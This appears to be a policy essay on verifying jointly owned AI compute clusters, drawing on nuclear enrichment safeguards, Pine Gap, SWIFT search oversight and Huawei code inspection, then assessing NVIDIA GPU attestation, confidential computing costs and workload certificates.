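Joint ownership made the negotiations harder. Walker, who used documents released by the British, American and German governments, found that the three partners struggled throughout the first year to agree on a common position. By late 1981, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors for the plant at Almelo. Walker concludes that the partnership slowed the talks but was still worth having because it itself helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Bargaining over access continued after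 the project ended. In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an oral history from the American laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA official recalls negotiating with the Urenco countries in 1985.

Co-owners of a cluster can't wait that long, since their chips would be out of date before the talks ended. They would do better to agree on access before they buy anything. Surprise visits would also help them less, because a visitor may notice altered pipes at an enrichment plant but not a change of workload on a cluster.

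A right to inspect is also worth little if nobody pays for inspections. Glaser expected the IAEA's limited budget to let it inspect few, if any, of the large new plants then planned in countries with nuclear weapons. Operators had little reason to encourage better inspection methods, since a higher standard at a new plant might create pressure to modernise the old ones. More recently, Urenco's three governments have joined the IAEA and the United States in turning a decommissioned plant into a centre for testing inspection technology and training inspectors, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA Centre of Excellence launched at Capenhurst*.

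### What shareholders received at Angarsk and Eurodif

Russia found a simpler way to keep foreign shareholders away from its technology. In September 2006, its state nuclear corporation, Rosatom, announced an international enrichment centre at Angarsk in Siberia. According to Glaser, in 2009 the Russian state company TENEX owned 51 per cent of the centre, and companies from other countries could acquire up to 49 per cent between them. TENEX had founded the centre with Kazakhstan's national nuclear company.

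The centre stores and processes enriched uranium, which it buys from the enrichment plant on the same site under a contract guaranteed by the Russian government. The plant isn't part of the centre and had no foreign owners. Its technology isn't kept at the centre, so the centre's foreign shareholders can't learn the plant's secrets there, and TENEX can take every strategic decision without them. The US National Academies likewise reported that foreign partners would not take part in operations or have access to the technology.

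A cluster organized this way would give its members shares in a company that buys time on a machine they don't own. The shares would give them no right to ask what else the machine was doing. This would suit members who only want computing time, but not those who fear what the host will train.

Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, gave its foreign shareholders a stake in the plant, but only the French partner had access to the technology. Iran held a share but didn't receive the enriched uranium. A shareholder in another country's plant may have a good legal claim to the product, but the host country can still block delivery. Iran could at least tell that no uranium had arrived, whereas a co-owner of AI compute would find it hard to tell that a model had been substituted.

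### Know-how that left the partnership

Urenco's worst failure was the theft of its centrifuge designs. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for one of its Dutch subcontractors, stole them in the 1970s and took them to Pakistan, where he became a key figure in the enrichment programme. Khan and an international network later secretly supplied enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, and perhaps to others, according to Glaser. Public Citizen's *Urenco Limited* (2004), a critical profile by an American advocacy group, notes that critics have blamed lax security at Urenco's operations for contributing to the spread.

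Khan got access to the designs through a job, so rules about what shareholders may see wouldn't have stopped him. Inspections of uranium wouldn't have exposed the theft either, because no uranium was missing. The Cardiff treaty now requires each country's security agency to tell the others promptly about any loss or suspected leak of classified information, then to investigate and report the results. This is a sensible rule for any group of co-owners, but it helps only after someone notices a loss or suspects a leak.

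A partner can also legally take the technology elsewhere. On 29 June 2026, Urenco announced that the British government had formally asked it to help re-establish production of reactor fuel for defence purposes. British submarine reactors use weapons-grade uranium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) finds that the treaties give the other partners no explicit power to stop Britain from building a separate military plant. The Almelo treaty forbids commercial use of the technology outside the partnership, but a military plant wouldn't be commercial. The treaty's ban on weapons-grade uranium covers only the joint plants, and only material for nuclear weapons.

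Germany, the Netherlands and France could still try to block the supply of centrifuges through their companies' votes in ETC. But that would be an internal company matter, and the public might never learn of it. The Dutch government seems unlikely to object. It told its parliament that when Urenco was set up, Britain had reserved the right to use the technology for national defence, and that Urenco was "obliged to cooperate". The panel says it isn't clear whether anyone documented that reservation at the time.

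Co-owners of a cluster could face the same problem if their contract covers only the shared machine. A member might obey every rule there and still use the weights it trained for military work in its own data centre. If the others object to that, they need to prohibit it in the contract and get evidence from outside the shared building to check whether the member has complied.

### Weighing uranium and counting computing time

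Nuclear inspection relies on bookkeeping. In a guide for designers of enrichment plants, the IAEA explains that inspectors treat a plant as one or more "material balance areas", where everything that enters, leaves or remains can be measured. If an area starts the year with 100 tonnes of uranium, receives 40 and sends out 30, it should then hold 110 tonnes. The operator takes stock first, then inspectors count containers, weigh and measure a random selection, and may send samples to a laboratory. Seals and cameras help show whether anyone has disturbed the material since the last check.

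Computing time can be balanced in a similar way. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours available each day, and the declared workloads, maintenance and idle time should add up to that total. The IAEA distinguishes between records that are almost wholly false, partly false, and repeatedly false by small amounts. The same distinction makes sense for chip-hours, and the smallest errors are again likely to be the hardest to find.

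Inspectors can also test a sample of uranium to find out what it is, without relying on its label. A chip-hour leaves no sample to test, so once it has passed, the co-owners have only the records and whatever the workload produced. They therefore need trustworthy measurements taken while the workload is running.

Checks on the building carry over better to data centers. IAEA inspectors carry detailed plans through a plant and look for anything the plans don't show. Co-owners could send someone to count the processors and compare the equipment with the plans. The count would establish how many chip-hours the accounts must cover.

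A material balance can show that uranium is missing, but it can't show that someone has copied a model's weights, because the original file is still there. A cryptographic commitment can show that the original hasn't changed, but not how many copies exist. The weights are more like Khan's designs than like the uranium, and in one way they are worse to lose. Pakistan still had to build centrifuges from the designs, while a thief with a finished model only needs enough chips to run it. Co-owners therefore have to prevent copying rather than rely on an inventory to reveal it.

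## Pine Gap, SWIFT and Huawei's evaluation centre, where overseers worked inside

Some governments have kept people permanently inside a system that another party controls. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, leave an enrichment plant after each visit and rely on seals, cameras and the operator's records until the next one. Australians help to manage Pine Gap, a US–Australian intelligence station in central Australia, and have access to decisions there. At the US Treasury, overseers check a log of American searches of payment data from SWIFT, a company that carries messages between banks. In England, engineers with British security clearance read source code written by Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. A co-owner of a cluster might want access to decisions, logs and code, because each leaves a lot hidden.

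### Australian managers at Pine Gap

Pine Gap is a satellite surveillance base near Alice Springs. The United States supplies the satellites and Australia the land. According to *The Myth of a ‘Joint’ Pine Gap* (2026), a critical article from Declassified Australia, ministers say the station supports intelligence cooperation, early warning of ballistic missiles and verification of arms-control agreements. A country that hosted an AI cluster designed and largely run by a stronger partner would be in a similar position to Australia.

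Australian governments describe their rights at sites like Pine Gap as "full knowledge and concurrence". Full knowledge means that the government understands in detail what each capability on its territory does. Concurrence means that it has agreed to host the capability, but not that it approves every task. Under the same rule, the host of a cluster would know about and have agreed to its capacity to train large models, but the operator wouldn't need the host's approval for each training run.

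Stephen Smith, then defence minister, explained these principles to parliament in June 2013. The Strategist's *The US–Australian joint facilities and the invention of General Knowledge* (2013) disputes Smith's account of when the doctrine began. The Canberra Times' *Pine Gap protects our sovereignty, US deal stays* reports that a later defence minister, Richard Marles, called this framework "not set and forget" and said it changes with technology, threats and opportunities.

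The claim to full knowledge rests largely on the posts that Australians hold. According to a prime minister's statement in PM Transcripts, an Australian government archive, the senior Australian at Pine Gap shares responsibility for managing the station with its head and has ultimate responsibility for its physical security. Australians fill other senior management posts too. At Nurrungar, a second joint station that has since closed, they made up about 40 per cent of the staff in the main operational areas, and their senior officer became deputy commander. The prime minister concluded that this involvement in both operations and management meant the government could be sure of knowing about every aspect of the work.

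A co-owner would gain a good deal from having a deputy head at the cluster and people on the operations team. The deputy would normally hear about new equipment before it arrived and help decide which projects got priority, and its people on the operations team could see whether the operator followed those decisions. Responsibility for physical security would also let the co-owner control who enters and what equipment leaves.

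Secrecy limits how widely the Australians can share what they know. Christopher Pyne, then defence minister, told parliament in *Ministerial Statement* (2019) that relatively few people could receive briefings on the most sensitive work, and that governments should therefore make periodic public statements. The previous statement was in June 2013, five defence ministers earlier, according to The Strategist's *The joint facilities* (2019). Parliament has also had trouble finding out more. Its Joint Standing Committee on Treaties sought on-site access to Pine Gap and enough information to judge whether a treaty action was in the national interest, and recommended a protocol for handling security-sensitive treaties in future.

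A state that co-owned a cluster would have to settle the same question within its own government. If its people inside the cluster may report only to a few cleared officials, the rest of the government has to rely on those officials' judgement. A minister deciding whether to stay in the partnership couldn't easily check their conclusions, even if they were correct.

Staff can also know what a station does without hearing about a particular decision. Declassified Australia recalls an occasion when the United States put all its major bases on nuclear alert without telling the Australian prime minister, although the alert would probably have involved its bases in Australia in any war. Staff at a shared cluster could likewise know the machine thoroughly and miss a decision made in another capital, such as a plan to use the finished model in a weapons programme.

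### Desmond Ball and the station's changing purpose

Desmond Ball, an Australian scholar of strategy, studied the American facilities for four decades and wrote an early book about them, *A Suitable Piece of Real Estate*. According to *Des Ball*, the Australian Institute of International Affairs' account of an event about his work, he at first supported Pine Gap but came to worry about its changing function. He thought the station no longer provided a unique intelligence capacity and had become closely involved in remote-controlled American military activity. He had also begun to question whether the alliance with the United States was worthwhile on balance.

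Ball can easily be made to sound more hostile to Pine Gap than he was. Richard Tanter of the Nautilus Institute, who wrote several studies with him, calls Ball's conclusion on whether keeping the base served Australia "reluctant". Tanter himself argues for weighing the advantages and disadvantages again. In *Mystifying Pine Gap, Distorting Des Ball*, he objects to how another writer, Brian Toohey, presented Ball's views.

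Ball's later worry is serious for co-owners because it doesn't depend on anyone having lied. A government can consent to a facility for one purpose and find years later that it serves another. This could happen faster on a cluster, where chips that train a weather model can train a military one the next day without any change to the equipment. Consent to the cluster itself would then give the owners little protection unless new kinds of use also required their agreement.

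Ball and his colleagues could follow some of the changes at Pine Gap from outside. Nautilus Institute's *The Pine Gap project* lists their reports, including one entirely about the station's antennas. Nautilus Institute's *The Joint Facilities revisited* (2012) includes a key to photographs of the site, and figures from parliamentary sources on its antennas, staff and Australian budget. The antennas are visible from outside, and a new one is a sign that the station is doing more, or doing something different. An outsider could also count a data centre's buildings or cooling units, but these would look much the same whatever the chips were computing, so co-owners need some record of the work itself to follow changes of use.

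### The log of searches at the US Treasury

The arrangement for SWIFT data includes such a record. Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began ordering SWIFT to hand over payment messages stored in the United States, to help trace terrorists' money. At the time, SWIFT kept all the relevant messages on two identical servers, one in Europe and one in America. According to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), SWIFT split its storage into a European zone and an American one on 1 January 2010, so the Treasury needed a new arrangement to keep the programme going. The European Parliament refused its consent to a first agreement but accepted a revised version, which came into force that August.

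The Treasury gets messages from SWIFT in batches rather than by searching SWIFT's own servers. It normally sends a monthly request, with a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol checks that the request is as narrow as possible and that the Treasury has justified it. If Europol approves, SWIFT must send the data. From December 2018 to November 2021, Europol took two days on average to check each request, and the Treasury reported in 2022 that Europol had never found one that broke the rules. Europol doesn't see the messages themselves, so it can't tell what the Treasury does with a batch after it arrives.

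The Treasury keeps the SWIFT messages on a separate system with no connection to any other database. Before searching them, an analyst must enter existing evidence that links the subject to terrorism or its financing, and the software won't run the search without it. A log records who made each search, when, the search terms and the justification. The software also aborts any search that could return more than 10,000 results.

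Under the European Union's *Agreement on the processing and transfer of financial messaging data* (2010), independent overseers may review every search, either live or afterwards. They may demand a better justification and may block any search that appears to break the rules. The European Commission appoints one overseer and SWIFT appoints the others. The two most recent published reviews give these figures:

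| Period | Searches checked | Searches queried | Searches blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| January 2016 to November 2018 | 39,020 | 645 | 53 |
| December 2018 to November 2021 | 29,807 | 697 | 114 |

The overseers thus blocked about one search in 740 in the first period and one in 260 in the second. Most of the queries in the second period were routine audits. Of the 114 blocked searches, the overseers stopped 22 as they happened and caught 92 when they reviewed the log later. About half used search terms that were too broad or contained errors such as a misspelt name or two swapped digits in an account number. In the other half, the link between the person searched for and terrorism was too remote.

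A low rate of blocking could mean that the analysts are careful or that the overseers are lenient, and the totals alone can't show which. But the overseers seem willing to refuse both sides. European authorities can ask the Treasury to run searches for them, and by the Treasury's count, 44 of their 508 requests in the later period had too little evidence of a terrorist link to go ahead.

The overseers catch most bad searches afterwards, but they finish checking every search within one working day. The Treasury says that nobody passes on any results until the overseers are satisfied, which makes the delay less of a problem. Co-owners might apply the same rule to a cluster by keeping a new model's weights in the building until reviewers had read the records of the training run, though how well this worked would depend on the measures to stop people copying the weights.

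The log is useful to the overseers because it contains the whole query. If an analyst searches for a name, an overseer can see the name in the log and compare it with the evidence. The records of a cluster's job scheduler would show an overseer little more than the user's own label for the workload, so the overseer would have to open the code and perhaps the data to check that label.

The overseers' workload also matters. The Treasury's analysts made an average of 828 searches a month in the later period, or roughly 40 per working day, and a few people can read that many short entries. A cluster may run fewer large training jobs, but each takes far longer to understand. Stopping one by mistake is also expensive, because thousands of chips may stand idle while the overseer and the user argue.

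### Checks on the overseers

The Commission appoints the EU's overseer at the Treasury, but the United States must agree to the choice and grant the necessary security clearances. According to an earlier European Commission report, the EU's overseer was still waiting for some clearances for part of the period from 2016 to 2018, and only SWIFT's side could review searches live. The EU's overseer later reviewed the searches from those months. On a shared cluster, a member that wanted less scrutiny could keep an inspector out by vetting them slowly, so the owners would do well to clear several people before the cluster starts work.

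The two sides also review the whole arrangement together every few years. In March 2022, the EU sent two Commission officials and two experts from data protection authorities. They had access to the log of every search in the review period, and they examined 20 randomly chosen searches and found no breach. But they couldn't see some of the information in the sample because it related to ongoing investigations.

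Twenty searches out of 29,807 is a very small sample. If one search in a hundred had broken the rules, a random sample of 20 would have missed every bad one about 82 per cent of the time (0.99^20). A sample of that size can expose a system that has broken down badly, but the EU relies on the overseers, who read every search, to catch smaller problems.

The reviewers had to sign non-disclosure agreements with civil or criminal penalties, and the Treasury could read their report before publication to point out classified or sensitive material. The Treasury won't reveal how many messages it receives because, it says, terrorists could use detailed figures to avoid the message types and regions it watches. The Commission was still satisfied, but it was reviewing an agreement that the EU itself had made. After an earlier review, the digital rights group EDRi published *Is the Commission’s report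 on Swift agreement biased?* (2013).

SWIFT also employs independent auditors, who test the system's security and watch the deletion of old data. They are needed because the overseers read a log that the Treasury's own system produces. The auditors are probably the best safeguard against an incomplete log, since they can examine the system as well as the log entries.

Even so, the auditors once missed a copy. The Treasury must delete messages within five years if no search has extracted them. While moving data to new storage, with an auditor watching, it mistakenly left behind a batch delivered in April 2015. The batch was deleted from the searchable database on time in March 2020, but the raw copy remained. The Treasury noticed it and told the auditors that September. A week later, they watched the deletion, confirmed that no backup existed and asked for daily notifications about that storage.

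Analysts couldn't search the leftover copy, so it probably did little harm. Still, this was a small system in a guarded room, and both sides had an interest in deleting the file. Making sure that no spare copy of a model exists is harder for a co-owner, because a training run saves the weights many times and a rival may have good reason to keep one.

If the EU finds a breach, it can suspend the agreement at once. This gives the EU some leverage because the American programme needs a steady supply of European data. The Treasury's promises about data it already holds would still apply after a suspension, but the EU would have to trust the Treasury to keep them.

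### Huawei's source code in Banbury

A log of jobs is only as reliable as the software that writes it, so co-owners also have reason to inspect the cluster's software. Britain tried this kind of inspection with telephone networks. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010, after Huawei and the British government agreed on ways to reduce the risk of using Huawei equipment in important national networks. The centre's engineers examine Huawei's products for weaknesses and report to the government and the telephone companies.

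Huawei owns the centre, which is an odd position for an inspector, so the two sides added several safeguards. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2019) describes them. All staff need the same level of security clearance as British intelligence officers, and the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sponsors their applications. New recruits work under escort until their clearance comes through, which typically takes six months. One recruit failed the vetting in 2018 and had to leave.

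The head of the NCSC chaired the oversight board, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy and members from the government and the telecommunications industry. The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre each year to check whether it could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. In the 2018 audit, the firm made only one finding, a minor one about the timely delivery of information and equipment.

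The centre's new building, fully in use by November 2018, had to satisfy both sides. British security teams judged it secure enough for the centre's sensitive work, and Huawei's headquarters approved it to hold all of the company's source code. Co-owners could use a similar room to inspect one another's code, or a manufacturer's, without taking copies away.

This kind of inspection takes more people than reading a log. The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018, counting those who had accepted a job offer, and it completed 39 product evaluations that year. The NCSC wanted every relevant product evaluated at least once every two years, which the centre achieved on average. AI software changes quickly, so the owners of a cluster would probably need to repeat their inspections more often.

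The board thought well of the centre but found serious faults in how Huawei developed software. It also found that Huawei had made no material progress on the problems reported the year before and that its plans for fixing them were inadequate. The board could offer "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks. Its members, including Huawei's own representatives, agreed the report unanimously.

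The board oversaw the centre and advised the government. Unlike the SWIFT overseers, who can block a search themselves, the board had to rely on others to act on a bad report. Co-owners who set up a code inspection would therefore need to agree beforehand on what happens if the inspectors aren't satisfied. They could agree, for example, that the operator may not install the software.

### Matching the inspected code to the running code

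The most important finding for co-owners was that the inspectors couldn't confirm that the equipment in British networks ran the code they had read. Programmers write source code, which other software turns into a binary, the machine instructions that the equipment runs. A binary is very hard to inspect directly, so the usual solution is to build a new one from the inspected source code and compare it with the one installed on the equipment.

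This works well only if the build is repeatable, so that the same source code produces the same binary every time. Otherwise the two binaries may differ for harmless reasons, such as a date stamp or a different version of the build tools, and an inspector can't easily tell those differences from a deliberate change. The NCSC wanted all Huawei products used in Britain to have repeatable builds, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. The centre could then routinely check the installed binaries against the source code it held.

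Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* on the 2019 findings warns that a supplier could give the inspectors a clean version of the software and install another one in the network. Identical Huawei hardware could also be running different builds in different parts of the same network, some with known bugs fixed and others without. An inspector who checked one machine therefore couldn't assume that the next one ran the same build.

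Li and Soo reported in *UK chides Huawei equipment security flaws, rules out Chinese state* that the board didn't blame the Chinese state for the defects. Poor engineering was enough to leave the inspectors unable to answer a basic question after more than eight years of work. It would also have made deliberate tampering harder to find, because inspectors who are used to unexplained differences have less reason to suspect any one of them.

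According to Converge Digest's *UK's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation*, the board's 2020 report described a security flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use, and the board still had no confidence that Huawei would complete its reforms. In its next report, the HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) found that work on matching binaries to source code had advanced as expected during 2020, but it saw no overall improvement towards the software quality the NCSC expected.

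By then, the British government had told telephone companies, in July 2020, to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was American sanctions, which restricted Huawei's access to chips. The sanctions would have forced Huawei to redesign its products, and the NCSC didn't think it could vouch for the new designs. Even if the centre had matched source code to binaries perfectly, the result would have applied only to the products it had already examined.

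The owners of a cluster can avoid part of this trouble by buying only software with repeatable builds. Each owner could then build the approved version itself and compare its hash with the one in each chip's attestation, so the owners would not have to copy binaries off thousands of machines.

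## NVIDIA's confidential computing and what a GPU can attest

Co-owners can compare their approved software with an attestation only if the cluster's chips can produce one. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic in AI training, could not do this for years. NVIDIA, an American chip designer, added a TEE to its GPUs in 2023, according to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, was the first to have one.

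NVIDIA designed its confidential computing for customers who use someone else's computers. Without it, the operator of a server can read a customer's data and model weights while the server processes them. A co-owner needs the same protection for its own workload, but it also wants evidence about the other co-owners' workloads, and confidential computing helps much less with that.

### From the factory key to the signed report

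NVIDIA hasn't published a full specification of its system. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) pieces together how it works from patents, the open parts of the software, and experiments on a server with H100s. According to the paper, attestation begins in the factory, where each GPU has a unique secret key permanently burned into it. Only a security processor inside the GPU can use this key. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for each GPU, which lets anyone check that a signature came from that chip without learning the secret key.

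A GPU must load firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, before it can run any program. During secure boot, code that nobody can alter starts first and checks NVIDIA's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it. Each piece then checks the next in the same way. Once the firmware has loaded, the hardware prevents any change to it until the GPU resets, according to the white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

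Secure boot blocks firmware that NVIDIA hasn't signed, but a distant co-owner can't learn from it which signed version is running. The GPU also measures its firmware by computing a hash of each piece. It combines these measurements with its factory secret to make a second key, the attestation key, which signs reports. The factory key signs a certificate for the attestation key, so a co-owner can trace a report to one GPU.

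The user's own software does the checking. According to Gu and colleagues, it first collects a chain of five certificates leading from the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate, on which all the others depend. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case someone has tampered with the server's copy, and checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

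It then requests the report from the GPU. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. It also identifies the versions of the firmware and the driver, the software through which the rest of the server controls the GPU. The user's software downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of reference values for those versions and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means the GPU isn't in the expected state. If everything matches, the user can declare the GPU ready and start sending it work.

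### The link to the server's main processor

The GPU's report does not identify the training program. To identify it, a co-owner needs a second report from the server's central processing unit (CPU), which loads programs and sends work to the GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that NVIDIA's confidential mode works only with Intel or AMD CPUs that have a suitable TEE of their own.

The user's software runs on the CPU inside a confidential virtual machine, an encrypted part of the server that behaves like a separate computer. The CPU measures the software loaded into this virtual machine at launch, then signs a report of the result. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how a remote party checks this report together with one from the GPU. The CPU's report identifies the software, and the GPU's report shows that the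 software is using a genuine GPU in a known state.

The driver and the GPU also agree on a secret key and use it to encrypt the data that passes between them. A firewall in the GPU blocks the operator from its protected memory and from most of its control registers, which store its settings. When Gu and colleagues read every register address on an H100, about 8 per cent returned a value in normal mode and only 0.02 per cent in confidential mode. That still left 1,042 readable fields, and the researchers want NVIDIA to explain what those are for. They also found that the operator could see some information about the traffic, though not the encrypted contents, and reported their findings to NVIDIA.

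NVIDIA offers a design in which a model's weights stay encrypted until the server passes attestation. A separate key service then releases the decryption key into protected memory. A co-owner that ran this key service in its own country could store a model on the shared cluster without giving the operator any way to decrypt it.

### From one GPU to a full rack

Training a large model takes many GPUs, which constantly exchange results over fast links. NVIDIA's first confidential computing software for the H100 could protect only one GPU in each virtual machine. A later mode for servers with eight H100s or H200s covers all eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them, and attestation checks both. This mode leaves traffic between GPUs unencrypted for speed. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) adds that the H100 doesn't encrypt its memory either, and that the next generation, Blackwell,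 encrypts both.

The generation after that, Rubin, extends the protection to a whole rack. NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72 in January 2026, and VentureBeat calls it the first platform to do this. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the rack's 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs form a single security domain.

| Generation | GPUs protected together | Traffic between those GPUs |
|---|---:|---|
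| Hopper (H100, H200) | 1 at first, later 8 | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell (B200) | Up to 8 | Encrypted |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 72 | Encrypted |

A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would need about 139 of these racks, and a training run across all of them would have to send data from one protected domain to another. On the Blackwell server that Asad and Grunseid tested, confidential mode prevents the network card from reading GPU memory directly, as it usually does. The data has to pass through the CPUs at both ends, over a slower encrypted path.

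A new industry standard should make that detour unnecessary by bringing GPUs and network cards inside the CPU's protected environment. Every device involved must support it, and progress has been gradual. Gu and colleagues note that Linux, which such servers usually run, received initial support for encrypting and authenticating these connections only in February 2026.

On 21 October 2026, NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets frontier model developers run sensitive workloads on dedicated servers that belong to a cloud company, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The developer operates and verifies the environment itself, and NVIDIA says this keeps the owner of the infrastructure "outside the trusted boundary".

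That could suit a cluster in which each member has its own servers, unlike LUMI, where members share a pool of processors. Each member would depend less on the operator to keep its secrets, but the other co-owners would see even less of what that member was doing.

### What the protection costs

Confidential computing slows a cluster down, so co-owners have to decide whether the evidence and secrecy are worth the lost speed. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential computing company Confidential.ai, ran the same workloads on one server with eight B200 GPUs, with confidential computing on and off.

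| Workload | Cost of protection |
|---|---:|
| Inference with well-configured software | About 1–3% less output |
| Inference on one GPU with unmodified software | 34–39% less output |
| Training a model with 41 billion weights | 13% more time per step |
| The same model, using lower-precision numbers for speed | 24% more time per step |
| Training a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion weights | 11% more time per step |

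(A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each piece of text.)

Confidential computing does not slow the GPUs' arithmetic. The extra time goes on encrypting data sent between GPUs and passing each CPU command through an encrypted channel. The large losses in inference performance come mostly from software that makes the GPU wait while results are copied out, and better software removes nearly all of these losses. NVIDIA, which tested inference with the Qwen 3.5 model, likewise advertises up to 98 per cent of unprotected performance.

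Training is harder to speed up because the GPUs have to combine their results at every step. Asad and Grunseid regard the resulting slowdown as a limit of the hardware. With a slowdown of 11 to 13 per cent, a training run that normally took 100 days would take 111 to 113, which seems tolerable for states that would otherwise have to build separate clusters. But the measurements come from a single server and leave out the slow path between servers, so a run on thousands of GPUs could slow down more. The study also assumed the system was secure and measured only the slowdown.

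### What a valid report leaves out

Suppose a co-owner declares a workload and gives the others valid reports from the CPU and the GPUs. The others then know that the GPUs hold keys certified by NVIDIA, that their firmware matches NVIDIA's reference values, and that the virtual machine started with software whose hash they recognise. If that software is a fixed program that runs an agreed test and prints a score, the reports give them most of what they need. Organisations have already used TEEs in trials of this kind.

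A training program is much more flexible, because the same program, with the same hash, can produce very different models from different data. The CPU's measurement covers the software at launch, so it can't show what the program was later used for unless that software also records its data and results.

A report is also evidence only about the GPU that signed it. If 9,000 GPUs in a cluster of 10,000 send valid reports, the co-owners learn nothing about the other 1,000, which might be idle, under repair or running an undeclared workload. A GPU still works with confidential mode turned off. With an inventory of the building, the co-owners would know how many reports to expect and could demand an explanation for any that were missing, but that explanation would need other evidence to support it.

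An attestation report also doesn't show how much computing a GPU did. The H100 has performance counters that track arithmetic operations, data traffic and power, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) discusses adapting them to measure use. Ansari considers them the cheapest way to meter a chip but also the weakest against an adversary, since engineers designed them for debugging. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that full confidential mode turns the counters off because the readings could reveal what a workload is doing. Co-owners who turn the mode on to protect their secrets therefore lose a possible source of evidence about one another.

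### Workload certificates

Baker and colleagues propose workload certificates to close part of this gap. These would describe a job and its result, whereas an ordinary attestation describes the machine and the software it loaded. Besides tracing a model to its code and data, the chips could certify that a model produced certain outputs from certain inputs or received a particular score on a test.

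A co-owner could give the others such a certificate as a signed record to support its claim that it had trained a model on the approved climate data. The others could compare the hashes in the certificate with those of the approved code and data, without needing to see the weights.

Certificates of this basic type help only with declared workloads, because a user could delete a certificate or never make one. Baker and colleagues therefore propose using secure boot to make certificates comprehensive. If a chip could start only with approved system software, and that software certified every workload, the user could not leave one out. Verifiers could then use the certificates to answer every question in the framework except whether anyone has a hidden cluster elsewhere.

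The hardest part is probably getting the system software to reliably identify the code, the model and the data, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. Weights and training data are both large blocks of numbers in memory, and a dishonest user might disguise them. If someone solves the identification problem, certificates would have an advantage over power meters and network monitors, which have to infer a chip's activity from outside, because system software on the chip's own server has direct access to the code and data.

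A certificate might prove that a model came from a data file with a certain hash, but the hash doesn't show whether the file contains rainfall records or radar images of warships. Someone all the owners trust, or a testing program they have all approved, would still have to examine the file.

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and finds that those most needed for treaties, such as proof of how a model was trained, are the least mature. For metering built into chips, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have the feature. Joint buyers of a new cluster could avoid most of the second wait by ordering only chips with the feature. They would need NVIDIA's help, because the GPU's secure boot checks for NVIDIA's signature, not theirs.

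### Trusting the manufacturer and its country

NVIDIA is involved in nearly every step of GPU attestation. It certifies the factory key, signs the firmware, runs the service that lists revoked certificates and publishes the reference values. The CPU's report depends similarly on Intel or AMD. A co-owner that checks all the signatures learns that the hardware matches its makers' description, but has to trust that the description is accurate.

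All three companies are American. If the United States co-owns the cluster, the other owners might fear that it could press a manufacturer for secret help. No attestation report could rule this out, because a GPU with a hidden design flaw would still have a genuine key and the expected firmware.

NVIDIA also has to work closely with its government. It recently announced in a press release that it was expanding its national security and export control programmes to strengthen oversight of how its technology is "sold, deployed and accessed worldwide". This means a foreign co-owner would rely for its evidence on a company with legal duties to another member, though it doesn't show that any tampering has occurred.

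Independent experts could reduce this dependence if they could inspect the system, but most of it is closed. Gu and colleagues, from IBM and Ohio State University, had to guess which of two security processors in the GPU handles attestation, because an NVIDIA talk named one and the company's patents named the other. They judged that the answer made no difference to security, but it is a basic point, and a co-owner's reviewers would probably do no better without NVIDIA's help.

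Baker and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could disclose detailed chip designs so that experts could scan finished chips and check that they match. They list comparing a scanned chip with its design files as another open research problem. Disclosure would also be a lot to ask of a company whose designs are its main asset, although the buyers of a cluster worth billions of dollars would have more influence than most customers.

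Specialists interviewed in 2024 said that hardware companies rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products. NVIDIA said at the time that it had no programme to reward people who report flaws. The specialists also wanted AI chips to have an area reserved for security functions, because a simple, separate part is easier to protect. But extra security can make a chip slower or delay its release, and customers mostly pay for speed. This is one reason some researchers prefer purpose-built security chips, separate from the GPU, which several governments could examine together.

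### The operator's physical access

The operator of a shared cluster can open the servers, and manufacturers promise only limited protection against someone with that access. Nertney and Mandakolathur say NVIDIA's confidential mode should withstand "basic physical attacks", such as attaching a device that reads the traffic between chips, but they exclude "sophisticated physical attacks". Gu and colleagues note that attacks on the inside of a modern GPU are difficult and likely to destroy it.

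An attacker can also target the CPU, because a breach of the confidential virtual machine running there undermines the GPU's protection. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers defeated the protections of leading TEEs, and Intel and AMD replied that such attacks were out of scope for their products.

This exclusion is easier to accept in commercial computing than in a jointly owned cluster. A cloud company that broke into its own servers to rob a customer would risk its whole business, and few of its staff would have the skill or equipment. The operator of a jointly owned cluster may answer to a state with capable laboratories, years of access to the machines and a strong interest in a rival's model. Attestation gives good assurance against outsiders and other members who use the cluster remotely, but its assurance against the operator is only as good as the building's physical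 security.

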